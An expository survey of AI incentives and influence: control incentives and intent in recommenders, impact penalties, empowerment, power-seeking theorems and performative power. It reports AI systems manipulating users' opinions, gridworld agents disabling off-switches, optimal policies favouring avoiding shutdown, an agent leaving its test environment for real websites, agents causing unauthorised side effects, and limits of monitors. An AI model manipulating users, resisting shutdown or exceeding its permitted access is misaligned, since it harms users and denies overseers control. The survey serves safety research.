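| Clicks | Neutral post | Political post | Political post, old opinion | Neutral post, new opinion | Additive intent | Subtractive intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
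| D + 2O | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | No | No |
| −D + 2O | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| D·O | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| D + 3O − 2D·O | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes | No |

All four cases have an instrumental control incentive on opinion. With a = 1 (the top row), the political post does better than the neutral one whether we hold the opinion at its old value or its new one, so neither kind of intent is present. With a = −1, the neutral post does better both times, so both kinds are present. In the third row, only converted users click, and only on political posts, so a click requires both conversion and a political post. In the last row, users like political posts until one converts them. They then click more on all posts but prefer neutral ones.

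### Prediction and blame

Intent predicts how an agent would react to changes in its surroundings. If a political campaign had already converted every user, a recommender with additive intent would switch to neutral posts, because there would be no users left to convert. If users instead became impossible to convert, political posts would lose their advantage for a recommender with subtractive intent. A recommender with neither kind of intent would show political posts in both situations. So with a = 1, removing the reward for changed opinions would not change what users see, and any effect on real users would continue.

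As for blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep it separate from intention. Their degree of blameworthiness for choosing action a over an alternative a′ is

$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}.$$

Here δ is how much more likely the bad outcome is under a than under a′ (or 0 if it is no more likely), c is the cost of an action, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less costs reduce blame. The overall degree of blame is the highest value given by any alternative. Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself. His δ is 1, but the cost of saving Tom can bring his blame close to 0. Suppose instead that six people will die if nobody pulls a lever, and that pulling it would give the sixth an 80 per cent chance of survival but wouldn't help the other five. The degree of blame for not pulling it is then at most 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other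 five.

By this measure, δ for the changed opinion is 1 in both versions of the recommender, since the political post always changes it and the neutral post never does. A lack of intent as Ward and colleagues define it would not be a complete defence in law. Their definition captures what lawyers call direct intent, where somebody desires the outcome for itself or as a means. Indirect intent extends to side effects that are almost certain. Somebody who bombs a plane to claim the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. A recommender with a = 1 that could foresee the change in opinion would be in a similar position.

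Whether we find intent also depends on the alternatives available to the system. Suppose we give the a = 1 recommender a third post, political and equally appealing, that does not change opinions. This post gets 1 click, so the system still chooses the one that changes them. If we compare those two posts, both kinds of intent are present, because the changed opinion is the only difference between them. With only the original two posts, the system's choice could not reveal this preference. The instrumental control incentive was present in both cases, which is a reason for designers to take it seriously even where they find no intent.

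Whether an influence counts as intended also depends on which variables we draw. We could make the appeal of the post a separate variable, A = D, with clicks U = A + 2O. This is the same recommender with a = 1, and the users and posts haven't changed either. But now the neutral post gets as many clicks as the political one only if we give it both the appeal and the new opinion. Like Alice's reasons for donating, these form a smallest set, so opinion now counts as intended, though it didn't before. The result changes in the same way under the subtractive version.

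### Beliefs and particular outcomes

Intent depends on the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to cause it by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. An instrumental control incentive depends on the real environment and what every optimal policy would gain or lose there, so Louis's mistake would not affect it.

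Ward and colleagues also refine the definition so that it concerns outcomes rather than variables. They fix an outcome only in particular settings of the random inputs, and require the set of settings, like the set of variables, to be as small as possible. Suppose a robot surgeon operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, and the patient dies anyway. The surgeon intended to influence whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

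Ward and colleagues' account of intention corrects a fault they find in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, which requires an intended outcome to be among the best the agent could get. If a recommender earns its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app still playing, then on the older account it intends people to watch only when they fall asleep, which it cannot affect. On the newer account, it intends them to watch only when its choice of content determines whether they do. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model.

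They also prove that intent has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, and Carey extends the result to subtractive intent. A missing path therefore rules out all of them. If there is a path, we need to know the functions to tell which are present, and for intent we also need to know the agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test that doesn't require looking inside the agent, and they try it on language models.

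### Learners that change their own data

Whether a trained system acts on an incentive depends partly on how it learns. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can do better by changing the data they will receive. For instance, a recommender that predicts clicks can do better by learning to predict more accurately or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Krueger et al. call an incentive hidden from a learner if the learner would not pick up the incentivised behaviour more often than chance, however much capacity and training it had.

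The first test is a prediction problem with two random targets, both with mean zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its variance at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, so doing this lowers the total error if the other target's variance is greater than that. In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. The experimenters give it the goal of maximizing its reward in the current round only, where defecting earns a higher reward. If it cooperates, it has found the longer-term benefit that they meant to hide.

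Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Gradient descent adjusts a prediction to reduce the current error, without accounting for the effect on the next target. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent. This could produce high failure rates, even though the loss function and environment had not changed. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 has an easier target later, so it scores well when the learners are compared and gets copied. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also sometimes failed.

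Krueger and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, and it changed the user base more at the same level of performance. Because they built the drift into the simulation, the experiment shows that a training method can amplify drift but doesn't estimate how large it is on real platforms. They also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it would never benefit from the changes it made. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the news recommender.

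Such an incentive can arise without an outer loop. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that training a recommender to do well over a long horizon gives it a direct incentive to manipulate its users, because their later preferences are then part of what it optimises.

### Which part is the agent?

The most serious objection to these definitions is that we can make an incentive disappear by changing how we draw the agent. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example based on Q-learning. A Q-learner estimates how much reward each decision will bring in each state and picks the decision with the highest estimate.

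Trained this way, the a = −1 recommender ends up with a table that contains 0 for the neutral post and 1 for the political post. If the agent is the whole system, its utility is the number of clicks, the path D → O → U runs through opinion, and the instrumental control incentive is present. If the agent is only the part that looks up the table and picks the largest number, its utility is that number, which depends only on the post. Opinion is then not on any path to the utility, so the criterion rules out both the incentive and the intent, and the change in opinion counts as a side effect.

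Under both descriptions, the machine shows the same posts and converts the same users, and its table contains a 1 for the political post only because users changed their minds during training. Carey accepts that influence which counts as a side effect in the second diagram may still be finely tuned to the system's objective. The soundness proof still holds, because it applies to whatever diagram we draw. But a designer who drew the second diagram would conclude that the system doesn't use influence as a means to its goal, which is correct for the lookup but doesn't help protect users.

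As a remedy, Carey suggests determining by experiment which variables are decisions. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, provides algorithms for this. The algorithms use the results of interventions to build a causal graph that includes the variables' mechanisms, meaning the rules that determine them, and then identify the decisions and utilities from that graph. They rely on the idea that an agent would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

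We could change the recommender's users so that their opinions no longer affected their clicks. If the system is still learning, its estimate for the political post falls from 1 to −1 and it switches to neutral posts. Its rule for choosing posts therefore depends on how opinions affect clicks, which supports the diagram with the whole system as the agent. But if training has finished and the table is frozen, the same experiment doesn't change the system's choices, and the lookup responds only when somebody edits the table. We would first have to decide whether the learning process is part of the system under study. More generally, Carey cautions that the result still depends on which variables we treat as mechanisms and which as ordinary variables, and leaves this for further research.

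For a safety analysis, it seems wise to treat an agent's training as part of the agent. The experiments with population-based training support this, because the incentive came from the selection among learners, which a diagram of one learner would omit. It is less clear how much beyond training to include. For example, a company that trains several recommenders to predict only the next click, then keeps whichever one got the most clicks over a month, adds an outer loop of selection.

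## Influence as a side effect, and penalties on it

Suppose that users' opinions have no effect on what they click, so that the recommender's utility is U = D. The political post still changes opinions, but no path leads through opinion to clicks, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinion and no intent to change it. It shows the political post because users like it, and they end up as polarised as they would if changing their opinions had raised its utility. Carey thinks real recommenders may change opinions as a side effect in this way if the most persuasive videos are ones that users would have clicked on anyway.

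### The impact incentive

To cover such cases, Carey compares what happens under the optimal policies with what would have happened under some baseline policy π′. We also choose a distance function δ and a threshold c > 0. There is an impact incentive on a variable W if every optimal policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(W^{\pi}(ε),\, W^{\pi'}(ε)\right)\right] > c,$$

where $W^{\pi}(ε)$ is the value of W when the agent follows π and the random inputs are ε. (Carey's printed definition restricts W to variables that are not downstream of the decision. This must be a slip, because the agent could not affect them.)

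For the recommender, let the baseline be the neutral post and δ the absolute difference between the two opinions. The impact on opinion is then 1, whether a = 1, a = −1, or clicks don't depend on opinion.

A graph permits an impact incentive on W if and only if W and some utility are both downstream of the decision. W need not lie on a path from the decision to the utility, although Carey and colleagues require this for a control incentive. If W is not downstream, it takes the same value under every policy. If no utility is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. If both are downstream, there is a model in which W and the utility both equal the decision. The only optimal choice is then D = 1, and a baseline of D = 0 gives W a different value.

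This criterion gives the same result for both diagrams of the Q-learner, because opinion is downstream of the decision in each. However, it rules out very little. Any agent worth building can affect its own utility, so the criterion rules out only the variables that the agent cannot affect.

An agent can also have an impact without an incentive for it. The chatbot trained on the human's utility may manipulate its users, but the respect-obey policy is also optimal and does not affect their requests. There is therefore no impact incentive on requests.

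The definition compares each user with the same user under the baseline policy, and nobody can observe both. Carey suggests comparing the distributions of opinions under the two policies instead, which an experiment can measure. This comparison misses individual changes that cancel out. If a feed turned every left-wing user right-wing and an equal number of right-wing users left-wing, the distribution would stay the same although all of those users had changed their minds.

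### Subtracting the impact

An impact penalty reduces the agent's utility by λ times the distance. The neutral post still scores 0, and the political post scores a + 2 − λ. The neutral post therefore scores higher once λ exceeds 3 when a = 1, and once it exceeds 1 when a = −1. With λ = 2, the recommender would show neutral posts to users who find political posts off-putting, but would still convert the users who enjoy them. The penalty has to be larger in the version without intent (a = 1) because users there also enjoy the political post itself.

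If the recommender can also show the political post that doesn't change opinions, which gets 1 click when a = 1, it chooses that post once λ exceeds 2 and never has to fall back on the neutral post. Carey notes that, more generally, a penalised objective produces the smallest impact possible for the utility the agent reaches.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, hoped that a penalty could make even a very powerful system safe with a crude goal, such as making paperclips. Their baseline is a world in which nobody managed to turn the system on. To give this world a probability, they send the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. Let X mean that the signal arrives. One of their measures describes a world w by a list $V_w$ of millions or billions of assorted quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of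 the Shanghai stock exchange, and sets

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

The idea is that a system could hardly seize power without disturbing some of these. Because R compares probabilities, effects that the system cannot foresee do not count. If serving apricots happens to sway a capricious voter who decides a close election, the system's impact still counts as low.

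Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments, and they doubted that anyone could find the right weight safely. A designer might start with a weight so large that the system does nothing and then lower it step by step, but a single step could take the system straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. With a = 1, for example, the recommender with two posts converts nobody at λ = 3.01 and everybody at λ = 2.99. They also warned that many low-impact systems could have a large impact together.

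### Choosing the baseline and the distance

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) treated the baseline and the distance as separate choices and built small gridworlds to expose the faults of each. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry human. If the baseline is the starting state, in which nobody has eaten the sushi, the agent takes the dish off the belt to keep it uneaten. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from falling off the belt and breaking. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks, as it does in the baseline.

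Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the comparison has to project both acting and doing nothing further forward to capture delayed effects.

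As for the distance, the simplest measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead. Let reach(x, y) be 1 if the agent is already at y, 0 if it can never get from x to y, and somewhere in between if it would take time. With s the current state, s′ the baseline state and S the set of all states, the distance is

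$$d(s, s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\left(\text{reach}(s', y) - \text{reach}(s, y),\, 0\right),$$

the average loss of reachability. They tested it in a gridworld where the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. Agents with the simpler measure took the short route under all three baselines. Agents with relative reachability took the longer, safer route.

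Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the most the agent could still earn under the i-th of them after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be doing nothing. The penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, ∅) \right|.$$

A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment makes many possible goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers should have given it. In the experiments, five random reward functions were enough.

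The absolute value matters for shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve more if it disables the switch, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize this. Turner and colleagues tested the alternatives in five gridworlds. The agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a human, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt or block a pallet that is moving towards a human. "Yes" means the agent behaved as intended.

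| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalty on losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No model to look ahead with | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
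| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In this test, relative reachability used an inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with their design choices, so the table mostly compares those choices rather than the two measures. The agent without a model fails because it looks only one step ahead. If it waits, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now seems to change little. In their worked example, the penalty is 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of γ = 0.996.

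In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where a single random reward function was enough to avoid many side effects on four tasks.

Both measures concern what the agent can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that they therefore protect the agent's own options. A recommender that could convert its users back at any time could still reach every state, so a penalty on irreversible changes would not stop it from converting them.

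### From gridworlds to office software

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that these measures work only in fairly simple environments, because the measures require the agent's surroundings to be observable. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by using a contract that lists in advance the relevant parts of the world, such as ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. An action a has side effects if do(a) gives any of these parts a different distribution than a null action would, and the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change.

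*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead measures departures from what the user authorised. Across 201 office tasks, 11 frontier models caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal. Ambiguous instructions made these side effects more likely, but the rate averaged 8.4 per cent even on tasks with a trap and no ambiguity.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that can do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. The penalty reduced the share of favours designed as traps that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the agents asking for help succeeded less often by the same amount.

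*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions. Its method adjusts the weight λ while the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This is better than guessing the weight, but a limit on the rate of violations gives little reassurance when a single violation would be disastrous.

### A new reason for control

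When U = D, the recommender gains nothing from influencing its users' opinions. A penalty adds an arrow from opinion to a new term in the utility, creating a path from the post through opinion to that term. For λ > 1, the recommender shows neutral posts, and its utility would fall by λ if it still showed them but opinions were as they are after political posts. Carey points out that penalising the impact on a variable gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on it.

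This is harmless as long as the agent can avoid the penalty by leaving people alone. But suppose a user with a = −1 is about to adopt a political opinion because of their friends. Neither of the recommender's two posts would prevent this. A third, calming post would, but showing it would lose one click. The table shows clicks minus penalty under two baselines.

| Post | Clicks | Baseline: the user's old opinion | Baseline: opinion after the neutral post |
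|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | −λ | 0 |
| Political | −1 | −1 − λ | −1 |
| Calming | −1 | −1 | −1 − λ |

If the baseline is the user's old opinion and λ > 1, the recommender does best by suppressing a change in opinion that it didn't cause. With the other baseline, it shows the neutral post and lets friends persuade the user.

Carroll and colleagues face this choice when they penalise a recommender for shifting preferences. They call a user's initial preferences a very crude baseline, since people change their minds anyway, and propose the preferences that the user would have developed with a random recommender. On the resulting metric, a recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 35 per cent worse in their simulation than a short-sighted one, which scored 40 per cent worse than one trained with the penalty. They measure distance as the engagement a recommender gets minus what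 the same items would have got under the baseline preferences. For our recommender this is (a + 2) − a = 2 clicks in either version, but 0 when U = D. A penalty based on this distance would therefore discourage profitable influence but miss pure side effects.

A baseline without the recommender still gives an agent reasons to interfere. Suppose a tutoring bot is rewarded for each test its pupil passes and penalized for changing what the pupil knows. Once the pupil has passed, the bot would gain by making them forget, just as the other agent gained by putting the vase back. The stepwise baseline prevents this, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that undoing an effect is sometimes right. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out if the wind could otherwise knock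 over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing would cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that such an agent could spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The same worry motivates caution, the requirement that shutting an agent down should not leave the human worse off than zero. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent's performance against that of an agent that always hands over to a human, which might be a safer default here too.

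Lindner and colleagues conclude that the distance has to reflect which effects are bad. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) does this by penalising only negative effects, relative to a stepwise baseline. But someone then has to supply the values that determine which effects are negative, and a general penalty was appealing because it would work without them.

The value of giving a system a new reason to control a variable depends on whether the designer knows how that variable should behave. Carey imagines a platform on which politically motivated authors are drawing users into extremism. If the platform's owners want the recommender to resist this actively, a penalty is suitable. To counter influences from outside the platform, the penalty would need a fixed baseline, because a baseline of what happens when the recommender does nothing would already include those influences.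 But if the owners only want the system not to manipulate users, while leaving them free to discover new interests for themselves, Carey prefers an objective that ignores the route through opinion instead of penalising it. The recommender with U = D would still polarise people under that objective, because it gains no utility through that route and so ignoring it would not change its behaviour.

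## How much influence an agent could have

We can use the incentive definitions to explain why the recommender changes its users' opinions, but not to work out how far it could change them with a different objective. That depends on the actions available to the agent and on its surroundings. In a post on agency, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list three measures others have suggested: channel capacity, power in Markov decision processes, and performative power. They note that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of users.

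### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states. Imagine that the agent uses its actions to send a message, and that somebody else tries to read the message from the state of the world afterwards. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that can get through, in bits. For an action A and a later state Y, it is

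$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; Y) = \max_{p(a)} \left[ \mathbb{H}(Y) - \mathbb{H}(Y \mid A) \right].$$

Here $\mathbb{H}(Y)$ is the entropy of Y, which measures how uncertain we are about Y, and $\mathbb{H}(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action A. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the action at random.

If the post completely determines the user's opinion, the recommender sends the most information by choosing the post with a coin toss. We then have 1 bit of uncertainty about the opinion before we know the post and none after, so the recommender's empowerment is 1 bit. If the opinion instead flips at random one time in ten, a coin toss is still best, but knowing the post leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits.

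*Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains that empowerment measures potential influence. The coin toss is only a way to find the maximum, and the agent need not choose its actions by tossing a coin. A recommender that shows everybody the neutral post has the same empowerment as one that shows everybody the political post. The value of *a* makes no difference either, because utility does not appear in the formula.

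We have to choose which part of the later state to measure. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to pick out the components of interest. A poor choice can hide a lot of influence. The chatbot's manipulation reverses every request, but the share of users who ask it to stop is still one half, so the bot has zero bits of empowerment over requests. If the sensor also covers the users' values, the bot has 1 bit, because requests match values only when the bot has not manipulated its users.

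### Power over many possible goals

We can also ask how well an agent would do if it had some other goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the power of a state s by averaging over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1 - \gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s) \right].$$

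$V^*_R(s, \gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can obtain from s onwards under R, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change, and rescales the rest to an average per step. (Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in the same kind of quantity, for a handful of chosen goals.)

Suppose an agent will settle in one of k adjoining rooms, and the reward for each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent's power is the expected reward of the best room, which is k/(k + 1). Its power is therefore 1/2 with one room, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

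If one door leads to a single room and another leads to two, the best of the three rooms is behind the second door two times out of three. The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power generalises this to rewards that are not independent. It requires a symmetry between two actions, meaning that we can relabel the states so that everything the agent can reach after the first action matches part of what it can reach after the second. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways to shuffle its rewards among the states favour the second action as favour the first. A switched-off agent stays in one state, while a running agent can reach many, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

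The theorem assumes an optimal policy and a finite environment that the agent observes fully. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the theory to nearly optimal policies. The symmetry assumption is harder to drop. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that an action can lead to more power without being more likely to be optimal. For example, suppose one door leads to a lobby with three rooms and another leads to a corridor with two different rooms, and the agent gets no reward for standing in the lobby or the corridor. The lobby has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But if the agent can also enter the lobby's three rooms directly from the starting point, going through the lobby wastes a step. The lobby is then never the best choice, while the corridor is best two times out of five.

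A more basic objection is that the theorem counts reward functions, and designers don't pick reward functions at random. They could choose one that rewards the agent for shutting down. A trained system also doesn't have to be an optimal policy for any simple reward function. The incentive definitions are more informative than power if we know a system's objective. Power is more useful when we don't know what goal training has produced and want to know how much a system with a bad goal could achieve.

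### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, designed a measure for firms that run digital platforms. It is the furthest that a firm could move its users, on average, by any action available to it. Write $\mathcal{U}$ for the set of users, $\mathcal{F}$ for the firm's possible actions, z(u) for the data describing user u as things stand, and $z_f(u)$ for what the data would be if the firm took action f. Then performative power is

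$$\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\right].$$

*Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that the definition also applies to the people who supply a platform's content. The definition can be used to predict what a platform could do or to measure what it has done.

The measure compares each user with the same user under a different action, so it can differ from empowerment. Suppose 90 per cent of users hold the political opinion after the political post and 10 per cent after the neutral one. As with the two lawns, these percentages could arise in more than one way. A tenth of users might react against whatever they see, while the rest follow the post. Or a tenth might always hold the political opinion, another tenth never hold it, and the rest follow the post. The table treats the neutral post, or no manipulation,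 as the baseline.

| Case | Empowerment (bits) | Performative power |
|---|---|---|
| The post fixes every opinion | 1 | 1 |
| A tenth of users react against the post | 0.53 | 1 |
| A fifth of users never change their opinion | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| The chatbot's manipulation, measured on requests | 0 | 1 |

A randomised experiment gives the same results in the second and third cases, so it could show only that performative power is between 0.8 and 1. It would show no effect in the last case unless the experimenters also knew the users' values.

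Hardt and colleagues intended the measure for competition policy. A firm with little performative power can do no better than serve its users as they are, while a firm with a lot of it can profit by steering them. In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power. Competition and outside options reduce it, and the ability to personalise increases it. For example, suppose one political post converts only half of the users and a second converts only the other half. A platform that has to show everybody the same post has a performative power of 0.5, but one that can choose a post for each user has a power of 1.

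Hardt and colleagues propose measuring a platform's performative power from outside by using jumps in how it displays content. Two posts may have almost the same score in the platform's ranking, yet one appears at the top of the page and the other lower down. If the top post gets far more clicks, most of the difference must come from its position. The platform could have put the posts in the other order, so this effect is a lower bound on its power.

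### Limiting the agent's capacity

A designer could try to reduce an agent's capacity for influence. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines feasible empowerment, which counts only the sequences of actions that fit within a budget. Suppose the recommender shows a user one post on each of ten topics, choosing between a political and a nonpolitical post each time, and each post determines the user's opinion on its topic. The recommender can choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, so its empowerment is 10 bits. If at most one of the ten posts may be political, 11 sequences remain, and empowerment falls to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits.

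This kind of limit holds whatever the system's objective turns out to be, but the number of bits doesn't measure harm. One bit is enough to decide whether to launch a missile, while the wording of a harmless email can carry hundreds. A limit strict enough to prevent every dangerous choice would probably also prevent most useful ones.

Capacity may be more promising as something to monitor. Nobody can list all the actions and states open to a language model that browses the web, so *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a related quantity from records of what the agent did. This quantity, effective empowerment, is how much information an action gives about a randomly chosen later state, given the current one. The method trains neural networks to distinguish the states that followed an action from states in other runs. In small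 text games where effective empowerment could also be computed directly, the rank correlation between the estimates and the direct values was 0.80 to 0.94.

They then tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen2.5 model on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. In three of its four domains, agents with more effective empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. In the fourth, online shopping, there was no clear relationship, and across all four together the correlation was only 0.39. In one exception to the pattern, the Qwen model did badly on tasks set in a copy of Reddit but still had high effective empowerment, because in 40 per cent of its runs it left the test environment and browsed real websites. An overseer would want to know about this behaviour, even though it counts as an error when measuring competence.

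In another test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 for invalid ones. The true value cannot be negative, and the negative score is a result of the approximation. Song and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use jumps in the score to detect an agent gaining access to restricted resources, without a list of forbidden actions.

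I would be wary of relying on such a monitor, because effective empowerment depends on the agent's actual policy, not the maximum over all policies. A recommender that always shows the political post converts every user, but its effective empowerment is zero because its action never varies and so carries no information. An agent that consistently pursued influence could therefore score lower than one that wavered between actions. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions.

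### Protecting the human's capacity

The other approach is for the AI system to keep the human's empowerment high. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed this in 2017 as part of a replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics. Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) and Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) later trained assistants on approximations of human empowerment. Such an assistant can't misjudge what the person wants, because it doesn't have to work that out.

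An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can give them influence that they have no use for. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to reach one of them. With one interface, the person can reach any of the goals. With the other, they can't reach any, but at each step they can flip one of seven irrelevant switches or do nothing. The switches allow 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The useful interface allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, since the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or reach none. The assistant would therefore choose the interface with the switches.

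Like a response incentive, human empowerment does not distinguish obedience from its opposite. The user has 1 bit of empowerment over the chatbot whether it obeys or does the opposite. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result about how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. If we scramble an interface so that pursuing each goal produces the outcome of a different one, the observer could learn just as much, even though the person never achieves their goal.

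Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, therefore base their measure on attaining goals. For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the probability that a person would attain it if they tried, according to a model of how people behave. The person's power is

$$\log_2 \sum_g C(g)^\zeta,$$

where ζ > 1 gives more weight to goals that the person can attain reliably. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. An obedient chatbot gives its user 1 bit, for the goals of continuing and stopping. If the bot does the opposite of what it is told, a user who asks for what they want attains neither goal.

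More options do not always make a person better off. Song and colleagues give the example of a salary negotiation, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. Heitzig and Potham's measure partly addresses this by allowing for people's mistakes. If a larger β means that people choose the best action more reliably, a robot using the measure would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or 19 for β = 3 and ζ = 2. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could. But Heitzig and Potham's measure treats all goals alike. Losing the ability to visit one's family would count no more than losing the ability to buy a particular brand of tea, unless someone decided in advance which goals to list and how finely to divide them.

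### Other people's power

An assistant that empowers one person may take power from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this in small gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. It counts the bystander as disempowered if their effective empowerment, summed over an episode, is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues trained assistants in 400 random layouts, with either the user's empowerment or the user's inferred goal as the objective. The table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander.

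| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
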